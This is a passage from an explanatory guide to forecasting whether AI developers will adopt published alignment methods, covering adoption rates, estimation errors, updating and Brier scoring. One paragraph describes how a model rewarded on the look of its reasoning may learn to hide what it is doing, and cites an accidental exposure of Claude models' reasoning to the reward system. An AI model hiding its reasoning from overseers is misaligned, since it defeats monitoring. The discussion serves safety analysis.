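The median lag matters most for a one-year forecast, but q matters most for forecasts of three years or more. Forecasters usually spend their effort on the lag because the dates of past adoptions are known, while technologies that were never adopted often left no record. A full list of the alignment methods published in, say, 2024 would give better evidence on q.

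Two earlier choices can affect the forecast as much as q does. Counting in cycles instead of calendar time raised the three-year chance from 13% to 59%. Changing the event from use by one developer to continued use under pressure by three developers lowered it from 67% to 27%. A forecaster needs to settle both choices before making small adjustments to the inputs.

### Errors and their direction

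| Error | Effect on the forecast | Size in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Counting adoption in name as protection | Too high | 47% instead of 27% |
| Borrowing medicine's 17-year average as the median | Too low | 1% instead of 47% |
| Ignoring methods that nobody adopted | Too high | 79% instead of 47% |
| Making the same adjustment twice | Too far in the direction of the adjustment | For the harm-only method, about 8% instead of 15% |

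A developer can unintentionally adopt a method in name only. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what it is doing, so Anthropic tries to keep its models' reasoning text away from the system that assigns rewards. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of that text to the reward system. The error affected three Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time.

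Double counting is the easiest mistake to make after reading a lot of history. A forecaster who has already raised q because a method only prevents harm may then halve the result because preventive measures spread slowly. Double counting can also push a forecast up, as when someone converts lags into replacement cycles and then shortens them again because AI companies move fast.

### When to update

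Silence is evidence. If no adoption has happened by month t, the chance that it never will is q / (1 − P(t)).

| Months without adoption by three developers | Chance that it never happens | Chance that it happens in the next 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 19% |
| 12 | 49% | 23% |
| 24 | 64% | 15% |
| 36 | 76% | 9% |

Adoption is most likely in the second year, because replication and first use take up much of the first. If no developer has adopted the method by March 2028, a forecaster should therefore lower the forecast only a little, but if none has by March 2030, the method will probably never be adopted.

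News about a stage should change the forecast more than a lack of news does. If a frontier developer replicates the result after three months, the chance of eventual adoption rises from 60% to 0.85 × 0.83, or 71%. With a median of 14 months still to go, the chance of adoption by March 2030 becomes about 59%. A failed replication on a large model should bring the chance of adoption close to zero. A partial replication, as with inoculation prompting, should lower it, and the forecaster should also check whether the variant clause still fits.

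It also makes sense to revisit the forecast after each main release by one of the five developers, after a serious incident of the kind the method addresses, and after a new law. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators judge whether current alignment techniques will still work on models three, six and twelve months ahead, and whether replacements will be ready if not. These judgements would bear directly on the last stage, since companies will drop a method that stops working. They would also be expensive and need evaluators about as skilled as senior alignment researchers.

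### How to score it

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Scoring the forecast at 12, 24 and 36 months uses more information than scoring it once.

| What happens | Average score with q = 0.4 | Average score if the forecaster ignores failures |
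|---|---|---|
| Three developers adopt after 20 months | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| They never adopt | 0.14 | 0.38 |

If the method succeeds, the careless forecaster gets the better score. The result for one method therefore isn't enough to tell which approach is sound, and the three dates are not independent tests. A forecaster needs a batch of perhaps 20 or 30 methods, chosen when they are published, before anyone knows which will become famous. If the forecasts are sound, about 47% of the methods given a 47% chance should be adopted.

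The forecaster should record the probabilities for replication, first use and spread to rivals along with the final number. If the final number turns out wrong, the forecaster can see which stage they misjudged. The stage outcomes are also known years before the main question resolves.
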